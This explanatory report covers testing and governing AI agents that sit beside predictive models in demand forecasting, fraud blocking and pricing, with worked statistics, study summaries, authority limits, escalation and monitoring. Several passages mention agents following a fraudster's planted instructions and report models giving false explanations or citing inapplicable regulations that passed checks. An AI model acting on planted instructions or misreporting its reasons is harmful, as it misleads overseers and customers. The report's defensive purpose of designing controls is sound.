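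Liu and colleagues conclude that more sophisticated models can be less rational because they overthink. Three models are too few to support that conclusion, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides sophistication. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) reports nine experiments, including some on stock orders and forecasting, and provides broader evidence that language models often share human biases. The experiments didn't include dedicated reasoning models, and today's leading models may well solve the newsvendor problem correctly. A company doesn't have to rely on a model to do so, because a line of code can calculate the order from the forecast, the price and the cost.

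People can still improve on automatic ordering. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where some merchants could change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. Giving them this ability raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation. The experiment also showed that better forecasts don't necessarily bring higher profits, so a company should measure both forecast accuracy and profit.

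### Which adjustments to keep

Companies call the improvement over the baseline "forecast value added". Doherty (2024) describes it as a way to evaluate each point at which people change a forecast, and a company can use it to evaluate an agent's changes too. For each adjustment, the gain is the baseline's absolute error minus the final forecast's. Calculating the gain requires the baseline, the final forecast and the outcome.

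The company should calculate the gain separately for each type of adjustment. In this invented example, an agent has made 400 adjustments to products with similar sales.

| Type of adjustment | Number | Average baseline error | Average final error | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reductions for holidays | 40 | 120 | 70 | 50 |
| Increases for promotions | 60 | 150 | 165 | −15 |
| Changes of less than 5% | 300 | 60 | 61 | −1 |

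Overall, the agent reduces the average error by 2 units, but all of the gain comes from its holiday adjustments. If the company stopped the other two types of adjustment, the average reduction would rise to 5 units.

A sensible rule is to apply a type of adjustment only while its average gain is clearly above zero, and to use the baseline otherwise. The agent can keep recording the changes it would have made, so the company can reinstate a type that starts to work. New types should start the same way, recorded without affecting orders.

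Some adjustments go in the right direction but too far, and the company can shrink these instead of dropping them. Using r and a as before, the multiplier that would have minimised the squared error on past cases is

k = Σar / Σa².

If the agent adds 200 units for each promotion and sales exceed the baseline by 80 each time, k is 0.4, so the software should apply 40% of the adjustment. If k is close to zero or negative, the adjustments are not worth making. In a 2024 study, Fildes and colleagues found that correcting for bias improved planners' adjusted forecasts, so the same approach may well help with agents.

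If an agent lowers forty forecasts for the same Spring Festival, the results are closer to one test than to forty, because one unusual year affects them all. Sales understate demand when a shop runs out of stock. If the baseline forecast is 100, the shop stocks 100 and customers want 130, recorded sales are 100. The baseline then looks perfect, and an agent that had correctly raised the forecast to 130 would appear to have made a needless adjustment. The company should exclude periods when stock ran out, or estimate the lost sales, before deciding which adjustments to drop.

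## Testing the whole system against the model alone

Suppose a bank has built an agent that reads a fraud model's score, investigates and decides whether to block a payment. To find out whether the agent is worth having, the bank needs to compare it with the fraud model alone. It can do this in three stages: a test on past cases, a shadow run (in which the system records its decisions but doesn't act on them) and a small randomised trial on live payments. Each stage is closer to real use than the last, so the system should pass one before starting the next.

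### Four systems on the same cases

The comparison needs at least four systems: a simple rule, the predictive model with a tuned threshold, the agent without the model, and the agent with the model. All of them must decide the same cases, which should be more recent than any the bank used for training or tuning.

The table shows invented results for 10,000 payments, 100 of them frauds of $500 each. As before, a false alarm costs $25 and an investigation costs 25 cents. The agent investigates every payment when it works without the model, but only 500 when it has the model.

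| System | Frauds missed | Honest payments blocked | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | $50,000 |
| Simple rule | 50 | 400 | 95.5% | $35,000 |
| Model with tuned threshold | 20 | 198 | 97.8% | $14,950 |
| Agent without the model | 40 | 300 | 96.6% | $30,000 |
| Agent with the model | 18 | 160 | 98.2% | $13,125 |

Releasing everything is the most accurate policy but also the most expensive, so the bank has to compare costs rather than accuracy. The last row improves on the model alone by $1,825, which is the agent's contribution. Comparing the last row with the simple rule would credit the agent with $21,875, most of which comes from the model. Testing the agent without the model shows whether the bank needs the model. The table shouldn't include an oracle that picks the better answer after the event.

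The total cost also leaves out some of the harm to customers. Blocking 160 people once costs the same $4,000 as blocking 40 people four times each, but the repeated blocks are much worse for those 40. The bank should also track how many customers it wrongly blocks, how often it blocks each one, and how long they wait to use their cards again.

Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, ran much of this comparison on real payments at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Their test set had 16,140 payments from nine weeks, including 813 frauds. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each payment along with the customer's recent transactions and gave it a risk level from 1 to 5. Levels 4 and 5 meant a block, although rules updated weekly from past errors could change borderline decisions. The researchers compared the agent with two versions of a gradient-boosted model, one trained once and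 one retrained every month.

Without the extra rules, the agent caught 5.0 percentage points more of the frauds than the fixed model but stopped 7.6 points less of the stolen money. With the rules, it beat the retrained model by 8.1 points on frauds and 7.8 points on money, but it also blocked more payments (6.08%, against 5% for the retrained model). When each system blocked exactly 982 payments, the agent's lead over the retrained model shrank to 3.7 points on frauds and 1.9 points on money, and both differences could have been due to chance.

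A fair test therefore lets both systems block the same number of payments, or penalizes each for its false alarms. It also uses an up-to-date model, since the agent still led the fixed model by 8.2 points on frauds caught when both blocked the same number of payments. Tan and colleagues intend their agent to review cases selected by a conventional model, but they didn't test the two together, so the table lacks the most important comparison.

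### Mistakes that distort the comparison

A sample with equal numbers of frauds and honest payments makes alarms look far more reliable than they are. At the real fraud rate of 1%, 29% of the fraud model's alarms are correct, but in the balanced sample 98% would be. Oversampling can also distort the evidence an agent sees. In *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, oversampling made the warning markers on accounts 50 to 135 times as common.

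Information from the future can leak into the test through the agent's tools. If the agent searches today's customer records to judge a payment from March, it may find a complaint the customer made in April. Each tool must return only what it would have returned when the payment was made, which excludes anything that had already happened but was not yet in the records.

Fraud labels also arrive late, because a customer may not notice or dispute a payment for months. Suppose an agent flags 80 of last month's 100 frauds, but customers have reported only 60% of them so far. About 32 of the agent's correct alarms will then look like false ones. The bank has to wait for most reports to come in before it scores the test.

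The same delay limits the information available to the model when it makes its predictions. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) uses a standard procedure to account for this in 21 days of simulated payments. The model trains on the first seven days and is tested on the last seven, with the week between representing the time it takes to confirm a fraud. The procedure also removes test payments by customers whose earlier fraud the bank would already have discovered.

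A threshold or prompt tuned on the test cases will look better than it is. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 60 test cases, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 70%. If their errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 81% on average by luck alone. The team should choose the prompt and threshold on earlier cases and use the test cases only once.

The language model's training data may have included the answers to a public dataset. Garnelo and Czarnecki checked for this by removing every example of one class from a table and asking the language model to label the removed rows. The eight classical methods scored zero, since they can't predict a class that is missing from their training data. The language model recovered the labels of two famous datasets, on breast cancer and iris flowers, almost perfectly, and those of two others to a large extent.

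Researchers often don't check whether the language model has already seen the test data. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reviewed five papers that used public datasets and found that none had checked for this. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) proposes a statistical test that asks a language model to complete rows from a dataset, or to say whether given rows exist in it, and compares its answers with those of simpler methods. A bank can largely avoid the problem by testing on its own unpublished records.

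Some outcomes have no label at all, such as whether the agent's report was sound, and companies often have another language model grade them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the grader's errors distort the result. If it accepts 90% of good reports and 30% of bad ones, an agent whose reports are good half the time will score 60%. The correction is

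true share = (measured share − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3).

People have to grade a sample to estimate the two error rates. In one of the paper's examples, it takes about 200 reports to narrow the uncertainty to 10 percentage points. The correction also needs separate error rates for each system if the grader is more lenient towards one of them.

### How many cases the test needs

When two systems decide the same cases, only the cases where exactly one of them is right can show which is more accurate. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, the agent overrode the classifier on eight of 60 cases, and six of those overrides were wrong. If good and bad overrides were equally likely, the chance of two or fewer good ones in eight would be

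(1 + 8 + 28) / 256 = 14.5%.

A split at least this uneven in either direction has twice that probability, so the p-value is 0.29. The result is weak evidence that the agent makes the classifier worse. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two systems on the same cases.

To plan a larger test, let q be the share of disagreements in which the better system is right. The number of disagreements needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

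n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q)))² / (q − 0.5)².

The table also gives the total number of cases, assuming the two systems disagree on 13% of them, as they did in that study (8 of 60).

| True split of disagreements | Difference in accuracy | Disagreements needed | Cases needed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 to 25 | 6.7 points | 29 | 220 |
| 70 to 30 | 5.3 points | 47 | 350 |
| 60 to 40 | 2.7 points | 194 | 1,450 |
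| 55 to 45 | 1.3 points | 783 | 5,900 |

If the systems disagreed on only 1% of cases, detecting a 60 to 40 split would take about 19,400 cases.

In these numbers, every error counts the same. A bank also wants to know whether the agent catches more frauds than the model alone. With the same rate of disagreement and the same split, testing that takes about 1,450 frauds. At 100 frauds a day, the bank would collect them in about two weeks, along with more than 140,000 honest payments. Having the agent investigate all of these payments, fraudulent and honest, would cost about $36,000. If the bank tests every fraud but only one in ten honest payments, and counts each sampled honest payment ten times, the cost falls to about $4,000. Tan and colleagues used a sample of this kind, but company policy kept them from disclosing the share of honest payments, so readers can't work out how many alarms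 would be correct in real use.

The bank can compare costs by calculating how much each system's decision cost on every payment and averaging the differences. It also needs an uncertainty range for that average that accounts for related payments. Tan and colleagues calculated theirs by repeatedly drawing customers at random, with all their payments, and recalculating the average difference. This range may still be too narrow, because one coordinated attack accounted for 206 of the 813 frauds.

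### Running each case more than once

An agent may block a payment in one run and release it in the next. The bank should therefore run each case several times with the same inputs and report how often the decision changes. These repeats don't count towards the sample size, since 60 cases run five times are still 60 cases. To estimate costs, the bank should average over the runs instead of choosing the best one.

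Published figures on repeatability measure different things. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) compared the exact text of answers to financial tasks across 480 runs. With randomness set to zero, two small models gave identical text every time, while a model with 120 billion parameters did so 12.5% of the time. The paper concludes that the large model is unsuitable for regulated work, but an agent can reword its explanation without changing its decision.

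*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measured the share of cases in which a model made the same decision in every run, using invented compliance alerts and data errors. The share ranged from 64% for Claude Opus 4 on data errors to 100% for a small Qwen model on compliance alerts. However, the hosted models had three runs per case and the local ones had eight, and more runs give more chances for the decision to change. If an agent makes its usual decision 90% of the time and one alternative 10% of the time, all three runs agree in 73% of cases, but all eight agree in only 43%.

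Newer models still sometimes change their decision when they are run again on the same case. In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 cases of the same two kinds (*DFAH-Bench*, 2026). On average, 95% of Terra's runs and 94% of Sonnet's gave the most common decision for the case. A case that splits two to one still counts as 67% agreement, so the decision could have changed in as many as 15% of Terra's cases and 17% of Sonnet's.

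The agents' tool calls, including inputs and results, matched the most common sequence in only 52% and 45% of runs. In one case, Sonnet searched for similar past errors in all three runs. The search returned nothing in one run and a record of 50 earlier cases in the other two, but Sonnet escalated the case every time.

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, found far less variation in 32 invented financial cases. Claude Opus 5 departed from its usual decision in one of 960 runs, when it referred a clear credit approval for review. But Han warns that an agent can be perfectly repeatable because it gives every applicant the same answer. In another of Han's tests, a single small model and a chain of ten agents built on it were each perfectly repeatable, but they disagreed on half the cases.

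Repeatability may not improve as fast as accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. A company should also repeat its tests when it changes the language model, since newer versions can do worse. In Tan and colleagues' test without the extra rules, the share of frauds caught was 22 percentage points lower with Sonnet 5 than with Sonnet 4.6.

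The bank should also check whether irrelevant details change the decision. Across 11 models in *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), irrelevant cues about authority changed 22.6% of verdicts in finance and demographic details changed 4.7%. Even a 4.7% rate could mean that a bank treats some customers differently because of their demographics.

### From a shadow run to a live trial

A shadow run can show how the agent handles missing data, slow tools or a long queue, which a comparison on past cases can't. The agent works on live cases while the existing system makes the decisions. The bank saves the inputs, the model's score, the tool results and the agent's decision, along with the time and cost. It can then see whether the agent finishes before the deadline and how many cases it would escalate. The bank in this example needs a run of about two weeks to collect 1,450 frauds, and must then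 wait for the labels.

A shadow run works well for demand forecasts, because sales usually show which forecast was closer, as long as the shop doesn't run out of stock. It is much less useful for prices, since nobody knows what customers would have done at a price they never saw. Its usefulness for fraud is somewhere in between, because if the existing system blocks a payment that the agent would have released, the bank may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent.

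Past cases have the same gap, and all the payments in Tan and colleagues' test had already passed the company's existing checks. In their replay, a customer's history also still included payments that the agent would have blocked. They leave a shadow test for future work.

The bank could fill the gap by releasing a small random share of the payments it would normally block. If it blocks 278 payments a day, 80 of them fraudulent, releasing one in 50 would let through 1.6 frauds a day on average, costing about $800. Releasing only small payments would cost less but would show nothing about large ones.

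In the randomised trial, the agent makes real decisions for a few customers chosen at random, and the model alone decides for the rest. The bank should assign whole customers rather than single payments, because blocking a card affects what the customer does next. Before the trial starts, the bank should also set its length and the losses that would end it early.

A small trial can detect some effects much sooner than others. Suppose the agent handles 5% of the bank's 10,000 daily payments. If it reduces false alarms from 198 to 160 per 10,000 payments, as in the table of invented results, the bank has an 80% chance of detecting the change after about 18 days. Detecting the fall in missed frauds from 20 to 18 would take about two years. Both would take longer if some customers make many payments. The trial is therefore mainly a check for unexpected harm, and the evidence for a small gain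 in fraud detection has to come from the earlier comparison.

### What published fraud studies report

Few published studies report enough for a bank to work out even the costs in such a comparison. Gabani surveyed 49 sources on language models in fraud detection, content moderation and related work. The 18 on fraud and investigation gave no clear figures for the time and money spent on each decision, and no evidence of calibration. One reported the running time for a whole batch, one the number of tokens used, and three included evidence from people who used or reviewed the system. Of the 14 moderation sources, four reported on efficiency or running costs. One of them describes a live trial in which a moderation system reduced views of unwanted livestreams by 6% to 8%.

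Gabani proposes five minimum questions for anyone who wants to use a language model in this work:

- How quickly must the whole process finish, and what share of cases will go to the language model?
- What does each call cost at the expected volume, and is the extra benefit worth it?
- Which outputs trigger an automatic action, which go to a person, and which lead to no action? Gabani includes calibration here, because a threshold is only as reliable as the probabilities behind it.
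- Does the evidence support the agent's explanations, and can tests detect invented ones?
- What happens when someone plants instructions or false records for the agent to read?

The checklist is useful, but only its question about cost relates to whether the agent improves on the predictive model. Gabani recommends reporting the effects on people separately, including reviewers' accuracy and workload.

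Tan and colleagues, who published after Gabani's survey, answer more of these questions than most researchers do. Their agent took a median of 1.3 seconds per payment because it gave only a risk level, and each call to Sonnet cost about 1.8 cents. When they asked it to reason first, the median rose to 47 seconds. They state which risk levels trigger a block, but they didn't test the agent against planted instructions or check how well the five levels match actual fraud rates.

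Gabani notes several limits of the survey. One person chose and classified all the sources, so it is unknown whether another reader would have agreed. The survey has few sources on traditional bank fraud, and companies may withhold operating details that could help criminals. Gabani also searched specifically for moderation systems in use but did no equivalent search for the speed and cost of fraud systems, which may explain part of the difference between the two fields. The counts stop in May 2026, and a brief check in July found newer papers that reported calibration or set a time limit.

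## Limits on authority, human review and monitoring in operation

An agent that has passed its trial will still make mistakes, and some will do much more harm than others. A wrong forecast does no harm until somebody uses it to order stock, while a wrongly frozen account can leave a customer unable to pay rent. A company should therefore set the agent's authority separately for each type of action.

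### Authority for each action

Han distinguishes four levels of authority: an agent can assist, recommend, act with approval or act autonomously. The right level depends on whether the company can reverse the action, how serious a mistake would be, how soon the decision is due and whether the person affected can contest it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on automated software security, treats reversibility as the most important criterion. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, use reversibility to sort agents' actions into 12 classes, much as Xu does, and consider a card block only partially reversible. By this criterion, an agent that works alone but can only read data is less risky than one that drafts bank transfers for someone to approve with a click.

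*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If a review takes ten minutes and a bank can hold a transfer for an hour, someone can approve the transfer. A card payment must be decided too quickly for this review, so the bank must either automate the decision within strict limits or keep the agent out of it.

Customers need a way to contest decisions because an error lasts until somebody notices it, and often only the customer knows that a freeze is wrong. An appeal protects customers only if the notice reaches them, gives a reason they can answer and leads quickly to someone who can lift the freeze. In Michigan, Teddy Broe did not see the accusation against him in time to answer it.

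The grid applies these criteria to three actions, with invented limits.

| | Freezing an account | Changing a price by 3% | Revising a weekly forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The bank can lift the freeze but can't undo a missed rent payment | The shop can restore the price, but some customers have already paid | Full, until the shop orders stock |
| Cost of a mistake | Days without money, or an emptied account if the bank wrongly does nothing | $2.70 per sale on $90 headphones | Unsold stock or lost sales |
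| Time available | Minutes | Hours or days | Days |
| Ability to contest | Poor, unless staff respond quickly | Customers can shop elsewhere but may not notice the change | Planners can see and correct the forecast |
| Agent's authority | Hold outgoing payments for two hours; only a person can extend the hold | Post the change within a total limit; a person checks a sample | Revise within limits; a person approves unusually large orders |

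The hold on the account ends automatically, so customers regain access even if the reviewers fall behind. The bank accepts some extra fraud as a result. The agent should have authority to post prices only after a successful live trial, and until then a person should approve each change.

An agent's authority can also depend on the amount at stake. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes that banks let agents take small, reversible actions on their own, require approval above a set amount, and prohibit some actions. It leaves the thresholds to future work.

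### Limits outside the agent

A hard limit is a check in the software between the agent and the system that carries out its actions. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a ceiling on every action, regardless of how confident the agent is. An agent that has misread a case or followed a fraudster's planted instructions may still be very confident.

An agent's authority needs limits on the combined effect of its actions as well as on each action. An agent that raises a price by 3% a day for ten days raises it by 34% in total, so the software should compare each new price with the last one a person approved. An agent with a $500 limit per refund can still pay out $500,000 in 1,000 refunds, so the company also needs a daily limit on the total.

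A limit on total spending should cover all of the company's agents together. Hsu and colleagues point out that one agent can retrieve data, another can prepare a transaction and a third can submit it, even though none of them could do the whole job alone. The best place for the limit is therefore where money leaves the company.

The simplest protection is to withhold dangerous tools from the agent. An agent without credentials for transfers cannot make them, whatever messages it receives. A company should test the credentials themselves, because an agent that a policy describes as read-only may still have credentials that allow it to change records.

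### When to escalate

Under the reject option, a system sends a case to a human reviewer when the review costs less than the mistakes it would prevent. Suppose a review takes ten minutes of an analyst's time and costs $5. With the same error costs as before, releasing a payment with fraud probability p costs $500p on average, and blocking it costs $25(1 − p). If analysts are always right, a review is worthwhile when both of these costs exceed $5, which is when p is between 1% and 80%.

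Real analysts make mistakes. If they are wrong on 10% of frauds and 10% of honest payments, a review costs

5 + 0.1 × 500p + 0.1 × 25(1 − p) = 7.5 + 47.5p.

A review is then worthwhile only when p is between about 1.7% and 24%. Above 24%, blocking the payment without a review is better for the bank.

Learning to defer trains a model to predict who will handle each case best. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, developed a version for fraud that estimates each analyst's chance of error, then assigns cases to minimise the total cost without exceeding anyone's capacity. It can learn from past cases that only one analyst reviewed, which suits a bank's records. The researchers tested it on teams of nine simulated analysts, so its value with real ones is uncertain.

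The best analyst can't take every case, so assignments have to account for capacity. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) explains that an analyst who is better than the others at everything should get the cases where the others are most likely to fail. Earlier methods would send her every case.

A bank can also escalate cases on which the agent and the predictive model disagree. Some rule like this is necessary because the agent in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* never escalated a case on its own. But disagreement can be far too common to be useful. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that uses a language model and a fixed rule to look for illicit Bitcoin transactions. In one version, the language model couldn't see the risk scores, and a case went to a person if the model disagreed with the rule or cited regulations that didn't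 support its verdict.

This version sent a person all eight illicit transactions in the test, but also 73% or 100% of the 80 legitimate ones, depending on the language model. Before adopting such a rule, a bank should therefore measure how many cases it escalates, and may have to limit it to disagreements about large sums.

### How many reviewers the bank needs

Suppose a large bank handles one million payments a day and escalates 0.5% of them. At ten minutes each, those 5,000 cases take about 833 hours, or 104 eight-hour shifts, every day. If reviewers spend only six hours of each shift on cases, the bank needs 139 people a day. Each additional 0.1% of payments escalated adds about 21 shifts, even if reviewers spend all eight hours on cases.

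The bank needs enough reviewers every day, not just on average over a month. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud dataset for research on learning to defer, therefore sets analysts' capacity for each batch of cases and allows for absences. If only 60 reviewers are at work and spend their full shifts on 5,000 cases, they have less than six minutes for each. The bank can then accept slower answers, accept weaker reviews, or send reviewers only the cases nearest the cost threshold, where a review is likely to save the most.

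### Reviewers and fluent explanations

A reviewer may read a fluent explanation and approve a recommendation without checking it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high-school graduates to judge AI answers to very hard science and maths problems. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The participants were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw one kind of explanation.

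| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60% | 54% |
| A summary of the AI's reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

A one-sided argument made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, and it was the explanation they most often rated as helpful. Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the fall from 54% to 47% could easily be due to chance.

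Explanations worked much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the American law-school admission test. People who saw a language model's explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the prediction and 60% for the AI alone. They followed 89% of the AI's correct predictions but corrected only 47.5% of the wrong ones.

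The two results may differ because a reader can check an argument about a passage of text, while most people in the science test couldn't solve the problems. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court rulings against people who don't respond to a claim, is also encouraging. Reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following bad advice.

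A bank's fraud reviewers should see evidence they can check, such as the customer's past payments, along with reasons for and against blocking. The bank also has to find out whether reviewers use this evidence. Hsu and colleagues recommend recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If reviewers approve almost every proposal immediately, the bank should treat the agent as acting without approval, even if approval is officially required.

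They also suggest testing reviewers by planting harmless wrong proposals, which are blocked before they take effect. If a bank plants 100 and the reviewers catch 60, the reviewers probably also miss about 40% of the agent's real errors, as long as the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

### Whether the explanation gives the real reason

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested whether language models correctly explain a predictive model's output. Five language models received SHAP values, which split a prediction into a contribution from each feature, and wrote explanations for 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education.

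The explanations gave the correct direction for a feature's effect in 71% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, the lowest share, and 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest. In 86% of the errors, the explanation presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. For example, one to five years' work experience always helped employees in one dataset, but GPT-4o-mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases.

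More women than men had that amount of experience, so the errors affected women more. GPT-4o-mini got the direction of the most important feature's effect right for 70% of men but 37% of women. A person given a wrong explanation may contest the wrong point or try to change something that was already helping. The two most accurate language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant differences of this kind between groups.

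A company can check these explanations automatically. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that extracts each feature's value, direction and rank from the text and compares them with the SHAP table. If anything doesn't match, the language model revises its explanation.

That check covers only the predictive model's score, and the decision may come from another part of the system. In Chaughule and colleagues' original system, the language model wrote justifications that cited regulations, but the fixed rule accounted for about 94% of the flags. The system checked that the cited text existed, but not that it applied to the case. When the researchers supplied regulations that didn't fit the case, one language model still flagged 90% of the violations. Of its 123 flags under the wrong regulations, 50 quoted one of them word for word, and all of these quotations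 passed the system's check.

The software should record which component determined the outcome, and any explanation to the customer should start from that record. For example, if a fixed rule blocked a payment, the customer should hear about that rule.

### How decisions shape the training data

The outcomes of blocked payments are unknown, which distorts retraining as well as testing. PyData's summary of a conference talk on fraud detection at the payments company Stripe warns against simply training the next model on the payments the company allowed.

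Suppose a bank receives 1,000 payments a month from new phones, and 100 of them are fraudulent. Its model blocks the 200 most suspicious, including 80 of the frauds. The 800 payments it releases contain the other 20 frauds, a rate of 2.5%. If the bank retrains the model on these 800, the data include none of the most suspicious payments, so the new model may give every payment from a new phone a 2.5% chance of fraud. That is below the 4.8% threshold, so the new model would release them all.

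| Month | Training data | Payments blocked | Frauds missed | Honest payments blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete past records | 200 | 20 | 120 | $13,000 |
| 2 | Payments released in month 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | $50,000 |
| 3 | Payments released in month 2 | 200 | 20 | 120 | $13,000 |

In month 4 the model releases everything again. The example assumes that each retraining uses only the previous month's data and that customers report every fraud promptly. Adding older data would make the swings smaller, but the most suspicious payments would still be under-represented in the training data.

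Counting every blocked payment as a fraud causes the opposite error. Month 1 would then appear to have 220 frauds in 1,000 payments, and the model would learn to block more honest customers.

The random releases that make a fair test possible also help here. If the bank releases one in 20 of the payments it would have blocked, it learns the outcome of ten more payments a month, about four of them fraudulent. Counting each of these ten payments 20 times brings the estimated fraud rate back to the true 10%. The four frauds cost $2,000, far less than the extra $37,000 lost in month 2. Ten payments are too few for a reliable estimate, so the bank should combine data from several months.

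An agent's decisions also affect the predictive model's training data. If the agent uses customers' messages to stop a certain kind of fraud, those cases drop out of the data. The model may then get worse at catching that fraud, and the bank might not notice until it switches the agent off.

An agent with a memory can also learn the wrong lesson from its own past decisions. Tan and colleagues gave some of their fraud agents a written summary of past outcomes, updated weekly. The share of payments blocked rose from 6.0% to 14.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 8.6% to 41.4% with GPT-5.4. One likely reason is that missed frauds leave clearer evidence than wrongly blocked payments. When the software instead accepted only specific rules that past outcomes supported, both agents blocked between 6% and 6.5% of payments.

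Random checks can also show whether the bank should keep automating a decision. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proves that outcomes which arrive late can't guarantee the current error rate unless the bank assumes a limit on how fast fraud changes. Deng's method therefore requires

upper estimate of past error + assumed change per month × average age of the evidence ≤ permitted error.

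Suppose the bank permits fraud in 1% of released payments and assumes that the rate changes by up to 0.2 percentage points a month. If its evidence is two months old on average, the rate could have risen by 0.4 points since then, so the upper estimate from that evidence must be at most 0.6%. To show this with 95% confidence, the bank needs about 500 checks, even if none of them finds fraud. With fresh evidence, it would need only about 300.

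In simulations on three datasets, this method automated 67% to 84% of decisions. The total review workload, including random checks, was 24% to 46% of cases. At one million payments a day, even 24% would be 240,000 reviews, but 104 reviewers can handle only 5,000. A bank would need fewer manual checks if customers reliably reported fraud.

### When one component changes

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) summed up a common problem in machine-learning systems as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A new language model in PitchCraft, for example, could change the prices by rating projects differently, even if nobody has changed the pricing model. If a bank recalibrates its fraud model so that an old score of 0.5 becomes 0.02, an agent told to investigate scores above 0.3 will ignore most of the cases it used to examine.

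The company may not know that a component has changed. A supplier can update a language model without changing the address or name that customers' software uses, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect such updates by repeatedly requesting a single token and comparing the probabilities the model assigns. Hourly checks of 189 services over about four months found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable. The suppliers didn't confirm the changes, so some may be false alarms.

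A bank can reduce the risk by using a fixed version where the supplier offers one and testing each new version before adopting it. *RADE* (2026) suggests running both versions on the same cases and measuring the share that end differently, for example with a block instead of an escalation. If 60 of 2,000 outcomes change, the share is 3%, and staff can inspect those 60 cases to see whether the new version is better. The bank also has to check the content of the answers, because they may contain a new price or a false explanation even when the type of outcome is the same.

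A bank that monitors only the number of flagged cases can miss a serious failure. In Chaughule and colleagues' system, the server sometimes cut off the language model's prompt because nobody had set the maximum prompt length. With a short limit, the language model returned no verdict in 70% of 120 cases, but the share of cases flagged stayed at about 58% because the fixed rule did most of the flagging.

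### Records, warning signs and fallback

To trace a bad decision, a company needs a record that the agent can't edit. For each case, it should contain:

- the versions of the predictive model, language model, prompt, tools and rules;
- every input, with its source and date, and every tool call with its result;
- the predictive model's output, the agent's proposal and the final action;
- the component or person that determined the outcome, and any limit that stopped an action;
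- the reviewer's decision and the time it took;
- the chance that the case had of random release, and its eventual outcome.

The company can calculate the main warning signs from these records and its regular tests.

| Measure | What a bad result may mean |
|---|---|
| Savings from the agent's overrides, compared with the model alone | The agent no longer improves decisions |
| Share of fixed test cases with a new outcome | A component has changed |
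| Share of cases with no score or no verdict | Part of the system has stopped working |
| Escalation rate and waiting time | The reviewers can't keep up |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Approval has become a formality |
| Successful complaints and the time taken to resolve them | Customers are bearing the cost of errors |

The company should decide in advance which results will switch the agent off and who can switch it on again. The software should switch it off automatically if it exceeds a spending limit or if several verdicts in a row are missing, then withdraw its credentials and cancel its unapproved actions. The predictive model then takes over fraud decisions, using its own tuned threshold, and the baseline model takes over forecasting. A shop can keep its last approved prices until someone has checked the model's recommendations.

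This works only if the predictive model can run without the agent. PitchCraft's pricing model can't, because a language model supplies two of its six features. A person would have to rate the severity and integration of each project instead. A fraud threshold may also need to change, since the best threshold for a model used alone may differ from the best one for a model used with an agent.

The most reliable way to keep the fallback ready is to use it all the time for a small random group of customers. If the predictive model decides without the agent for 2% of a bank's customers, the bank knows that the fallback works and can keep measuring what the agent adds. It also collects some training data that the agent's decisions haven't shaped.

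## Legal responsibility for the decision

When an agent wrongly blocks a payment, the customer's claim is against the bank. A company can't shift the blame to its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

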